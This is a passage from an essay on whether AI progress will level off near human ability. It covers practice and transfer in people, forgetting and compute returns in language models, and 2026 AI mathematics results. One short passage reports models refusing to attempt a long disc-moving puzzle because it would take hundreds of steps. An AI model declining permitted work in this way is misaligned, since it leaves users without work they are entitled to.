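Doctors also get poor feedback. A doctor who makes the wrong diagnosis may never find out, because the patient goes to another doctor. The feedback they do get can mislead them. For at least a year after a patient on the blood thinner warfarin had a severe bleed, the doctor was about 20% less likely to prescribe it to similar patients, even though it was still the recommended treatment.

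Chess players get much better feedback, because they soon find out who won and can check their moves afterwards. They still tend to decline after 35 or 40. But Lynette cites research in which each generation over a century chose the best move more often than the one before, and improved faster when young. Human brains can't have changed much in four generations, but later players had better books, better training and, more recently, computers to practise with. The level at which people plateau therefore depends partly on what others have already worked out, and can rise from one generation to the next.

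### How much practice explains

Anders Ericsson, who had trained SF with Chase, came to believe that the main difference between excellent and good performers was what he called deliberate practice. A tennis player who only plays matches with friends soon stops improving. In deliberate practice, a coach notices the player's bad grip, shows them a better one and has them check it after every swing until it becomes automatic. Then they move on to the next fault. Ericsson (2006) tried to explain experts' performance by the changes that such practice produces. He and his colleagues had earlier claimed that performance always rises with the total amount of deliberate practice. CogSci Summaries explains that, on this view, a child who starts at five and practises 30 hours a week will always be ahead of one who starts the same routine at ten.

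In 2014 Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined studies of how much practice explains differences in performance. It accounted for about a quarter of the differences in games such as chess, about a fifth in music and in sport, around 5% in education and 1% or less in professions such as programming and selling insurance. Lynette thinks practice matters so little in professions because nobody knows what to practise. Piano teachers have had centuries to find good exercises, but insurance salespeople have no agreed list of skills to work on and no coach to correct them after each sentence.

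Ericsson objected that most of these studies counted activities that were not deliberate practice, such as playing in a group or working without a teacher's guidance. In 2019 he and Kyle Harwell reanalysed only the studies that met a stricter definition. Practice then accounted for 29% of the differences, or 61% after correcting for errors in people's recall of how much they had practised. His objection is fair, and the lower figures probably understate what good coaching can do. But even 61% leaves more than a third of the differences to other factors, and some of the 61% may reflect talent, because people who improve quickly have more reason to continue practising.

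For a 2007 study, Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli asked 104 Argentine chess players about their training. Those who became masters needed about 11,000 hours of training on average, but one needed only about 3,000 and another more than 23,000. Some players had trained for over 25,000 hours without becoming masters. Starting age and the quality of coaching could explain part of this variation, and people's memories of their training are unreliable. Still, practice alone is unlikely to explain why one player became a master after 3,000 hours while others had not after 25,000.

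This is a smaller version of the contrast Sutskever drew between his two programming students. The fastest chess master needed about an eighth as much practice as the slowest, while Patel estimates that AI needs 100,000 times as much text as a person. If both comparisons measure sample efficiency, the differences among chess masters are tiny compared with the gap between people and language models, so whatever makes one player learn faster than another may have little to do with why people need less data than AI.

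Comparing twins makes it possible to separate the effects of practice from those of genes. In *Practice Does Not Make Perfect*, Miriam Mosing and colleagues (2014) tested how well more than 10,000 Swedish twins could tell apart pitches, melodies and rhythms. Overall, people who had practised music more did better. But when one identical twin had practised more than the other, that twin did no better. The same genes seem to have made people both musical and keen to practise. The title overstates the result, because the tests measured how well people hear music, and learning to play an instrument still takes practice. But the study suggests that thousands of hours of practice don't improve some underlying abilities.

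Lynette concludes that ability works like a multiplier on technique. SF fits this well. A running-time code is an enormous help, but someone who forgot the codes faster would have benefited less from it. The multiplier view also means that innate differences are not fixed handicaps, because a new tool can make an ability less important. A doctor with software that suggests rare diseases, for example, has less need to remember them for a year.

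### School, IQ and the most able

An extra year of school seems to raise IQ a little. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. The gain per extra year was about 1 point in studies of people who had the same IQ as children but stayed in school for different lengths of time, about 2 points in studies of increases in the school-leaving age, and about 5 points in comparisons of children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school.

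Caplan was therefore wrong if he meant that nothing people do can raise their intelligence. But the gains are small. An average person would need to gain 46 IQ points to reach the top one in a thousand, which at 2 points a year would take 23 more years of school. Nobody has shown that the gains would keep adding up for that long. Nor has anyone shown that a higher score always reflects better general reasoning rather than more skill at the kinds of questions used in both school and IQ tests.

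Some of what looks like the effect of school is also the effect of growing up. Alexander mentions Louis Benezet, an American school superintendent who had some pupils learn no formal arithmetic until they were about twelve. They caught up within months, apparently because a twelve-year-old can easily learn what takes a six-year-old several years. If so, a learner's development can replace a great deal of teaching, which counts in favour of comparing extra compute to a more capable brain.

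The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth found no sign of a point beyond which ability stopped mattering. Chollet thought more ability stops helping at the very top, since people with extreme IQs seldom do extraordinary things. The study has followed thousands of Americans who scored in the top 1% on a mathematics test at about the age of 13. David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and their colleagues divided them into quarters and found that the highest quarter went on to earn more doctorates, publish more scientific papers and register more patents than the lowest.

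Caddick and colleagues report that tests of general aptitude are poor at predicting who becomes an expert. These findings may be compatible, because studies of experts often cover people whom universities have already selected, and a test that helped to select them can't easily tell them apart afterwards. But patents and doctorates are partly prizes in a competition, so the gap in results may be much wider than the gap in ability, as with Einstein's discoveries. Those results still rule out the idea that extra ability stops being useful at the level of a bright graduate. Testing people can't show how far beyond the best of them extra ability would remain useful.

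### Forgetting in AI models

AI models don't lose knowledge through decay as doctors do, because a developer can save a model's parameters and load them unchanged ten years later. Interference does affect models, because training on something new changes the same parameters that store old knowledge. A model can lose much of that knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Alexander suspected that ordinary human forgetting is a milder form of the same problem.

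Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, measured how much a language model forgets when it learns new facts. They taught a model new facts and then retested it on general-knowledge questions. With ordinary training, its score on these questions fell by 89%. With LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added parameters, it fell by 71%. The researchers then gave the model a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots most closely tied to the new facts. The model learned just as much, but its general-knowledge score fell by only 11%. Most of the loss under ordinary training therefore came from the way the model was trained.

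The type of training also matters. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal compared reinforcement learning with training on worked examples. They found that when both methods taught a model a new task equally well, reinforcement learning did less damage to its other skills. They explain that a model practising on its own attempts tends to settle on a solution close to what it already does. This suggests that heavy practice on one kind of task, as with Sutskever's student, need not wipe out other skills, even if it doesn't improve them.

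Spending more compute on pre-training can make a language model harder to improve later. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Jacob Springer and colleagues gave the same instruction-following training to versions of a one-billion-parameter model saved at different points in pre-training. The version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens then did about 2% worse on several standard tests than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. The longer a small model trains, the more easily later changes seem to disrupt it. The extra compute went into training a network of the same size on more text, which is the closest thing in AI to giving the same student another year of school.

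Compute can also go into a larger network. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) found that models trained on random data, which contain no patterns to learn, could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that held for Chinchilla, its 70 billion parameters could store about 250 billion bits, 250 times the estimate for a person. That is less than a fifth of a bit for each token it read, so it could not have memorised most of its training text. The paper also found that once a model runs out of room, it starts to memorise less about individual examples and pick up more general patterns. Caddick and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors may recognise a disease more easily after forgetting the details of particular patients.

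A developer can also reduce forgetting by mixing old material into the new, or by training a new model from scratch on both. These methods take more compute and require the old data, but a surgeon can't repeat medical school every time a treatment changes. They help less if an AI has to learn on the job, as Sutskever and Reed want, because new material would arrive every day and retraining the whole model each time would be very expensive.

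The causes of human plateaus therefore carry over to AI to very different degrees:

| What stops people | Does more compute remove it in an AI system? |
|---|---|
| **Short life and ageing.** Nobody can practise for 10,000 months, and chess players decline from about 40. | Yes. Many chips can do centuries of practice in weeks, and a saved model does not age. |
| **Forgetting through decay.** Doctors lose what they don't use. | It does not arise. Saved parameters stay the same without any extra compute. |
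| **Interference.** Similar facts get confused, and new learning disrupts old. | Partly. Larger networks have more room and retraining restores what was lost, but longer training of a small model can make it more fragile. Better methods help too. |
| **Poor feedback.** Doctors often never learn whether they were right. | Only where a computer can check the answer, as in Go. Compute can't make a patient's outcome known sooner. |
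| **Lack of a better method.** SF was stuck until he thought of running times. | Partly. Compute pays for more attempts at finding one, with fewer successes per attempt as methods improve. |
| **Limits of the task.** A cigar machine has a top speed, and text is partly unpredictable. | No, but the limit may be far above the best human performance. |
| **Fixed capacity.** SF could still hold only about seven consonants. | Yes, if the shortage is one of size. A flaw in the network's design may need a new design. |

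## What more compute has bought, below and above the human level

A machine can avoid most causes of human plateaus and still level off for other reasons. Developers have used extra compute for training on text, for reinforcement learning and for longer thinking time, and the returns from each have been quite different.

### What a hundredfold increase buys

Training on text has brought poor returns on compute by any ordinary standard. Forethought notes that in measurements OpenAI published in 2020, halving the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times as much compute. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Users could easily tell each model from the one before, but we would expect to notice a difference in almost anything given 70 times the resources.

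In October 2025, Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote Forethought's essay, estimated the returns to thinking time and reinforcement learning from charts OpenAI had published. The charts show how its reasoning models o1 and o3 scored on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. With 100 times as much thinking time, o1's score rose from about 20% to about 80%. Ord found similar rises for other reasoning models and tests, though some combinations levelled off below 80%.

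A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score less, from about 33% to 66%. That changes the odds of a correct answer from about 1:2 to 2:1, a factor of 4. The hundredfold increase in thinking time raised the score from 20% to 80%, which changes the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. Reinforcement learning would need a second hundredfold increase to gain the other factor of 4, so matching a hundredfold increase in thinking time takes a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning, or twice as many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). OpenAI's chart for o3 fits this fairly well. Over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning, the score rose from about 26% to 88%, a factor of about 21 in the odds.

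Ord then compared both with pre-training on text. Based on two earlier estimates, he assumed that a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute, roughly the step from one GPT model to the next, improves performance as much as a thousandfold increase in thinking time.

| Use of the extra compute | Increase that lifts a typical reasoning score from 20% to 80% | Increase worth one GPT generation |
|---|---|---|
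| Pre-training on text | about 20 times | 100 times |
| Thinking time | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

The figure of 20 is not Ord's, but it follows from the others if the exchange rates stay constant.

Reinforcement learning provides little information per unit of compute because a long task may produce only one grade. Ord estimates that it provides less than a ten-thousandth as much as pre-training does.

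At first, developers could still scale up reinforcement learning with little extra compute, because they had started with so little of it. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises total training compute from 1.01 units to 1.1. Once the two are equal, the same increase raises the total from 2 units to 11. A chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point in July 2025. Ord calculated that another millionfold increase from there would take five new data centres for every chip in the one xAI had used, and five years of the world's electricity. Developers could still afford to give models more thinking time, but they pay for training once and for thinking time on every question. Ord concluded that developers might no longer be able to turn more compute into more intelligence effectively.

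A year later, OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate that the average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute, very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. That is a modest amount of thinking for a result that professional mathematicians had not managed to prove. The model must have become much better at using its thinking time, which counts against Ord's forecast. His measurements may still hold, because the results don't show how much training the model took. OpenAI may have used the large amount of extra reinforcement learning compute that his measurements imply, or its researchers may have found a way to use less.

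### Compute, data and methods

AI systems have improved while compute, data and methods were all changing, so we can't tell from rising scores what extra compute alone would have done. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that the compute a dollar buys has grown 1.5-fold a year and spending on compute 2.5-fold. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. Together, these three factors make effective compute grow about elevenfold a year. Because they multiply, we can divide the credit for that growth among them in proportion to their logarithms.

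| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total | Share if methods improve sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing | 1.5 times | 17% | 13% |
| More spending | 2.5 times | 38% | 29% |
| Better methods | 3 times | 45% | 58% |

The last column uses a higher estimate that Genewein and colleagues also cite. Forethought, using figures from Epoch AI, attributes about 40% of the growth to methods. So more compute accounts for roughly half of the growth, and crediting all recent progress to compute greatly overstates its returns.

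The rest, labeled "methods", can also include gains from better data. Researchers estimate this factor by measuring how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same score, so anything that reduces the compute counts, including cleaner text or practice problems that resemble the test. These figures fit Patel's claim that better data produced most of the gain as well as they fit the claim that better algorithms did. The estimates also describe training, and they provide little evidence about reinforcement learning on long tasks, where data and method are hard to separate.

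Some of the improvement may have mundane causes. Goedecke, in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, repeats a story that OpenAI's first attempt to train GPT-4 used a number format too coarse for adding up many small values, which can ruin the total. He argues that fixing such mistakes may save more compute than any brilliant idea. He also thinks that some apparent gains in intelligence are gains in persistence. When researchers asked models to solve a disc-moving puzzle by writing out every move, the models refused to try because it would take hundreds of steps, although they could easily write a program to do it. Training could make a model more persistent without improving its reasoning.

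Goedecke adds that people are poor judges of progress near their own level. We can spot a weaker mind's mistakes, but when we disagree with a stronger mind, we are the ones who are wrong. So AI progress could seem to slow down around the human level just because we can no longer see it.

### Will cheap models catch up?

Cheaper chips and published methods help every developer, including one with hardly any money. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will eventually let the poor developer nearly catch up with the rich one. They use a simplified Chinchilla formula, in which C is training compute:

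L = 1.7 + 1070/C^0.155

A "meek" developer always spends $1,000 on each new model. The leader starts with the same budget but multiplies it by about 3.6 every year. For both developers, hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and methods by a factor of 2.8. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows about fourfold a year and the leader's about fourteenfold.

| Years from the start | Leader's budget | Meek model's loss above 1.7 | Leader's loss above 1.7 | Leader's advantage |
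|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The leader's advantage peaks after a little over three years. It then shrinks even though the leader's budget keeps multiplying, because the leader has almost no avoidable error left.

The evidence for this is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens had closed much of the gap with the best models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. But when they compared models by size, the gap seemed steady or growing, though they call those data inconclusive.

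Even if the argument is right that the benefit of outspending everyone else levels off, it gives little support to the view that AI will level off where people do. The meek model catches up by getting better, losing 88% of its avoidable error in ten years on a fixed budget.

Gundlach and colleagues also give the best reply to their own argument, which is that a tiny fall in average error can hide a large gain in ability. A model has to learn arithmetic to predict the few tokens in ordinary text that complete a sum. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum with 100 plausible answers. A model that guesses at random among them has a loss of about 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100) on that token. Learning arithmetic removes that loss but lowers the average loss by only 0.00046. On these made-up numbers, the leader's advantage of 0.03 after fifteen years could come from more than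 60 skills that the meek model lacks, each lowering the average loss as much as arithmetic does.

Small differences also matter more when a task has many steps, as Millidge suggested about people. In the paper's calculations, the leader stays ahead longer on tasks that need five correct answers in a row than on single questions.

Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their model applies to reinforcement learning at all. Its floor of 1.7 comes from predicting a fixed body of human writing, while an AI that trains on its own attempts learns from different material.

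### Past the best players

Board games give the longest record of machines approaching and then passing the human level. Under the Elo system used in chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about ten times as much. Garry Kasparov reached 2851 in 1999, and Magnus Carlsen set the human record of 2882 in 2014, a rise of 31 points in fifteen years. Stockfish, the leading free chess program, is rated above 3600 on lists compiled from games between computers.

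Those lists have their own scale, so a comparison with Carlsen is only approximate. But if the gap is 700 rating points, he could expect to score fewer than two points in 100 games. Programs passed the best people about two decades ago and kept improving for years afterwards. They can't improve beyond perfect play, but that limit is far above the level at which people stopped. Gundlach and colleagues expect returns to diminish again as programs get close to it.

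The record in Go is similar. When DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in 2017, the best professionals were rated a little under 3,700. The version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol was rated 3,739, and AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185.

DeepMind also tested AlphaGo Zero's network without letting it look ahead, so it played the move that seemed best. Its rating fell to 3,055, well below the top professionals. A few seconds of search per move added 2,130 points, which took the same network far above the best human players, with no sign of a barrier at the human level.

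### The limit of imitation

A language model learns mostly from what people have written, which is a better reason to expect progress to slow near the human level. Ord argued in 2025 that such a model should find it easier to approach the best human performance than to exceed it, because beyond that point it has nobody to copy. He compared it to a poor country that grows fast by adopting technology from richer ones and slows down once it has to invent its own.

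Training on human writing doesn't strictly limit a model to human ability. No person has read as much as a language model, so a model that combined what thousands of specialists know could outdo each of them, even if every idea it had was already known to at least one of them. Human writing also contains answers that took years to find, and a model that learned to predict them reliably would have to reach them faster than their authors did. But most text records what people already know how to do, and a model that imitated it perfectly would also reproduce people's mistakes.

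DeepMind's work on Go shows that being good at predicting experts' moves can differ from being good at playing. Its researchers trained one network to predict the moves of human experts and compared it with another that learned by playing itself. The self-taught network was worse at predicting professionals' moves but better at winning, and it overtook the first network within a day.

Self-play avoids the limit because it needs no teacher. The opponent improves whenever the player does, and the rules of the game determine who won, so a network can learn that a move is good even if every professional would call it a blunder.

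Mathematics has no opponent for a model to train against, but automatic proof checking is almost as useful. In the programming language Lean, a mathematician can write a proof so precisely that a computer can check every step, even if it couldn't have found the proof. A model can therefore attempt problems that no person has solved and still learn which of its attempts were right.

The model must succeed now and then to learn. If it solves a problem once in a million attempts, it learns nothing from nearly all of them. When answers can be checked, the model doesn't need anyone to copy, but it still needs the large amount of compute that Ord measured.

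### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics was a good test of Ord's point because by 2025 AI models had reached the level of very strong students, and only professional research was left for them to copy. If the human level were a barrier, progress should have slowed around then.

Progress sped up in 2026. In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes this as the first time a language model had settled a somewhat famous open problem. OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) on 1 August.

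On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical questions that have each carried a $1 million prize since 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. OpenAI's system proved that it can. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that this took 88 hours and 10,000 AI agents, which are copies of a model that work on their own for long periods.

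If every agent worked throughout, they did 880,000 hours of work, or about a century without a break, in less than four days. Chiang compared a fast program to an average programmer locked in a room for a hundred years, and doubted that the programmer would achieve much. These agents were considerably better than average, and they could share what they found. Chiang's example doesn't show how much a good enough programmer could achieve in a century.

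We can't credit the proof to compute alone. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on closely related questions for almost a year, with much help from AI, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI launched its agents after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Such news is useful in itself, because it gives others reason to think their effort won't be wasted. Buckmaster also asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on, or had access to, his sessions with the company's coding tool. By his account, OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training.

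OpenAI also set its agents to work on every other open Millennium problem, and announced a solution to only one that month. The company said it made the attempt because of the rumours and a "step change in performance" in its model. With a weaker model, 10,000 copies might have made no progress. The reader who doubted that 40 years would help where 20 had failed would expect that.

The 372 results from October came from a procedure that used much less compute, so they are better evidence of how capable the model itself had become. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the success rate was about 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. It soon withdrew three papers and repaired fourteen. Most of the results were general proofs, and only about a fifth were counterexamples, which a machine might find by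 trying many cases.

They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists under theoretical computer science. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who had heard rumours of the proof and rushed to publish their own milestone first.

The conjecture concerns the limits of what quick methods can guarantee. One example is the task of dividing the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Finding the best division of a large network can take impossibly long, but a quick method from 1995 always gets at least 87.8% of the links that the best division would. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that no quick method can guarantee more, unless every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve, which very few computer scientists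 believe. People had therefore reached the limit for this task three decades earlier, and a more capable AI can prove that the limit exists but can't raise it.

Then on 20 November Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. All the zeros in doubt lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they are all on its centre line. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a sliver at the strip's edges. One of OpenAI's October papers ruled them out in a quarter of the strip, and Alpöge's proof ruled them out everywhere except on the line.

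The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge did not write an ordinary paper. Reading that many pages at 50 a day would take almost 14 years. The volunteers who maintain Lean's main library of mathematics certified the proof after one day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled it and several independent checking programs had accepted it.

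No person could have written or checked such a proof by hand, so in this respect the result is well beyond the human range. This doesn't show that Claude reasons better at each step than a great mathematician. Torres cites a number theorist who says the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. A mind of ordinary professional ability might also produce a proof of this length if it knew all that material and never tired. Alpöge also guided Claude for months, whereas most of the October results came from a single prompt. We don't know how much of the proof depended on his judgement about which ideas to pursue.

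Forecasters had expected slower progress. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050. A panel of forecasters with excellent records gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Anyone who had inferred from human experience that AI mathematics would level off near the top of the human range would have been wrong by a wide margin.

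These results can't show where a ceiling would be, or whether the next hundredfold increase in compute will help as much as the last. OpenAI's failures also show little about this, because a model that fails after three hours might succeed after 3,000. Mathematicians also chose the problems, and may have chosen ones that looked solvable.

### Where nobody can check the answer

Even in mathematics, software such as Lean can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it was worth proving. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for the October results, but he expects some to follow once people or AI models understand the new ideas well enough to apply them elsewhere.

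Other fields have no equivalent of Lean. The economist Noah Smith, in an essay that Asia Times republished, considers whether people may already be close to the best possible performance at some tasks. Smith writes that Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics but would sound like any fairly smart person when discussing where to have lunch. Perhaps nobody could do much better, because the available facts give them so little to work with.

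Smith quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think this is true of a great many tasks. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance makes some error unavoidable and people are already near that limit. This is the same idea as the floor E in the Chinchilla formula. The view that human limits predict AI limits had lacked a reason for the two to stop at about the same level, and unavoidable error provides one.

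But nobody has measured how low the error in election forecasts can go, whereas we know that even the best forecaster of a fair coin will be wrong half the time. We know only how well election forecasters have done so far, and a good record by human standards can't show how much of the remaining error is chance. Before 2017, many Go professionals believed they were within a few stones of perfect play.

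Some work is also hard to classify as checkable or uncheckable. Smith gives the example of the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for chip factories. If one of these mirrors were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Nobody at Zeiss could write down the whole method, because it consists of many small tricks spread among the employees. An AI that watched them through sensors could suggest variations, and an instrument could measure whether each mirror came out smoother. The results can be checked, but each check takes as long as making a mirror, and more compute would not speed up physical steps such as cooling the glass.

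Smith's most hopeful argument is that some regularities in the world may be too complicated for a person to grasp but simple enough for a machine to use. His example is language. Linguists spent decades looking for rules that would let a computer speak naturally, and then language models learned to do it without anybody writing down the rules or building a checker for good prose. This shows that a model can master a skill that no computer can grade, but it is weaker evidence that a model can surpass people at such a skill, because these models learned by imitating human writing.

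## Whether training in one skill improves others

Developers can give a model almost unlimited practice in board games and mathematics, but far less in law, medicine or management. Practising some tasks can also improve performance on others, which is called transfer. The more transfer there is, the more the practice developers can provide will improve a model's other skills.

If training in one skill doesn't improve others, more compute produces only separate skills, each of which levels off when its own practice runs out. AI would then resemble Sutskever's 10,000-hour student, and developers would need the job-by-job practice that Reed thinks they lack. If training does improve other skills, more compute acts more like greater aptitude. Even slight transfer between skills could matter a great deal. Suppose work consists of 1,000 skills, and training one improves it by 10 points. If the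 other 999 each improve by only 0.1 points, their combined gain is about ten times that of the trained skill. If they each get worse by 0.1 points, their combined loss is about ten times the trained skill's gain.

### Transfer in people

In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had volunteers practise estimating the areas of rectangles. The volunteers got much better at rectangles like those they had practised on, but improved less on larger rectangles and other shapes. Thorndike came to believe that practice on one task helps with another only to the extent that the two tasks share elements.

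Psychologists now distinguish near transfer, to similar tasks, from far transfer, to tasks with little in common. A school that teaches chess to improve its pupils' arithmetic is relying on far transfer. The best summary of the evidence is *Cognitive Training*, by Fernand Gobet (who also studied the Argentine chess players) and Giovanni Sala. It combines 14 meta-analyses covering 21,968 people who trained in chess, music, video games or working memory (holding information in mind while using it).

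Many studies of whether training in one skill improves others compare trained pupils with pupils who did nothing new. The trained group may do better because its members enjoyed the attention or expected to improve. A fairer study uses an active control group, which spends the same time on another new activity. Studies that find a benefit are also more likely to be published, which inflates the average reported benefit.

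Gobet and Sala found that near transfer persists after correcting for placebo effects. Far transfer was negligible before any correction, and zero after they corrected for placebo effects and publication bias. The results varied little more than chance would produce, so the average is unlikely to conceal a programme that works well. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* reaches the same conclusion about sport, where companies sell general perceptual and mental training to athletes. SF's case was typical, since his long practice with digits did not help him remember consonants.

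These programmes usually give a modest amount of narrow practice to people who already have years of general experience. School is longer and much more varied, and it seems to raise IQ a little. Some skills also help indirectly. Learning to read may not make a child cleverer, but it lets them learn many other things from books.

### Training a model on mathematics alone

Transfer between skills is easier to measure in a model than in a child. Researchers can copy a model, train the copy on one subject, and compare it with the original on other subjects. Placebo effects don't distort the comparison, because models have no expectations about the training.

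Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems only. They graded only its final answers. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained the same model on 48,000 problems from the earlier team's collection. They also trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that had already learned to follow instructions. In each of 200 rounds, the model made 16 attempts at each of 512 problems, or more than 1.6 million attempts in total.

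The table gives scores before and after the training, in percent.

| Test | Qwen (Huan and colleagues) | Qwen (Cheng and colleagues) | Gemma (Cheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 → 87.8 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
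| HEAD-QA (medical questions) | 37.6 → 40.2 | 36.1 → 37.0 | 39.2 → 38.7 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Qwen's gains in programming and science look like the kind of far transfer that chess lessons don't produce in children. Huan and colleagues' version of the model improved more than Cheng and colleagues' version at mathematics, and also at programming, science and medicine. These results suggest that learning mathematics taught the model something more general.

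The rest of the evidence is less encouraging. Cheng and colleagues tested Qwen and Gemma on 14 skills outside mathematics after both models had been trained on the same problems. Qwen improved on eight skills and got worse on six, with a median change of about +2 points. Gemma improved on only four, with a median change of about −1. The two models moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 tests. However, Gemma had gained little in mathematics, so it had less to transfer.

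Some of the largest gains may come from learning to answer in the expected form rather than from transfer. The two teams gave the same original Qwen model the same planning test and got 10.7% and 54.3%, a difference that probably comes from how each team asked the questions and read the answers. A base model has only learned to continue text. It may give a correct answer in a form that the grader rejects, or go on to invent the user's next question, which Cheng and colleagues had to strip out of some responses. Practice of any kind could teach it to answer properly. Measured from the higher starting score, training on mathematics raised the planning score by about 12 points rather than 55.

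With 5,000 programming problems added to the mathematics, the model scored 46.2% on AIME 2024 instead of 33.1%, and its planning score rose to 72.1%. The total number of attempts stayed the same, so the model must have spent fewer of them on mathematics. The higher AIME score is hard to explain if mathematics and programming are separate skills. But instruction-following got slightly worse, and each result comes from a single training run, so a repeat might give a smaller difference.

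Other experiments found similar limits. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) reports that training in mathematics improved programming and vice versa, but neither improved reasoning that depends heavily on knowledge. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) used 92,000 problems in six fields. Mathematics, programming and science improved with practice in other fields, while logic, simulation and work with tables improved only with practice of their own. The paper attributes this to pre-training, which had already covered the first three fields heavily. If so, practice in other fields helps a model use what it learned in pre-training, and helps least in fields that pre-training barely covered. That supports Reed's claim that jobs with no written record will need their own practice.

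The training method also matters, because two methods can produce similar mathematical skill while only one seriously damages other skills. Huan and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen to imitate a larger model's worked solutions. It scored 52.0% on AIME 2024, almost as high as the earlier copy, but its score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%.

### Why practice can help one task and harm another

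Cheng and colleagues explain these mixed results by treating each answer as two steps. The model picks a strategy, such as algebra or checking every case, and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes the strategies that worked during training more common, and the change spreads to other problems that the model represents in a similar way.

In the simplest version of their mathematics, with a single practice problem,

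new odds = old odds × (change in odds on the practice problem)^s

Here the odds are for the model choosing a given strategy on another problem, and s measures how similar the two problems look to the model. Suppose practice raises the use of algebra from 20% to 80%. The odds go from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. If s = 0.5 for another problem, the factor there is the square root of 16, or 4, so the use of algebra on that problem rises from 20% to 50%. If only algebra works there, the model now chooses a working strategy 50% of the time instead of 20%. The same transfer does harm if every strategy except algebra works, because the model then chooses a working one 50% of the time instead of 80%.

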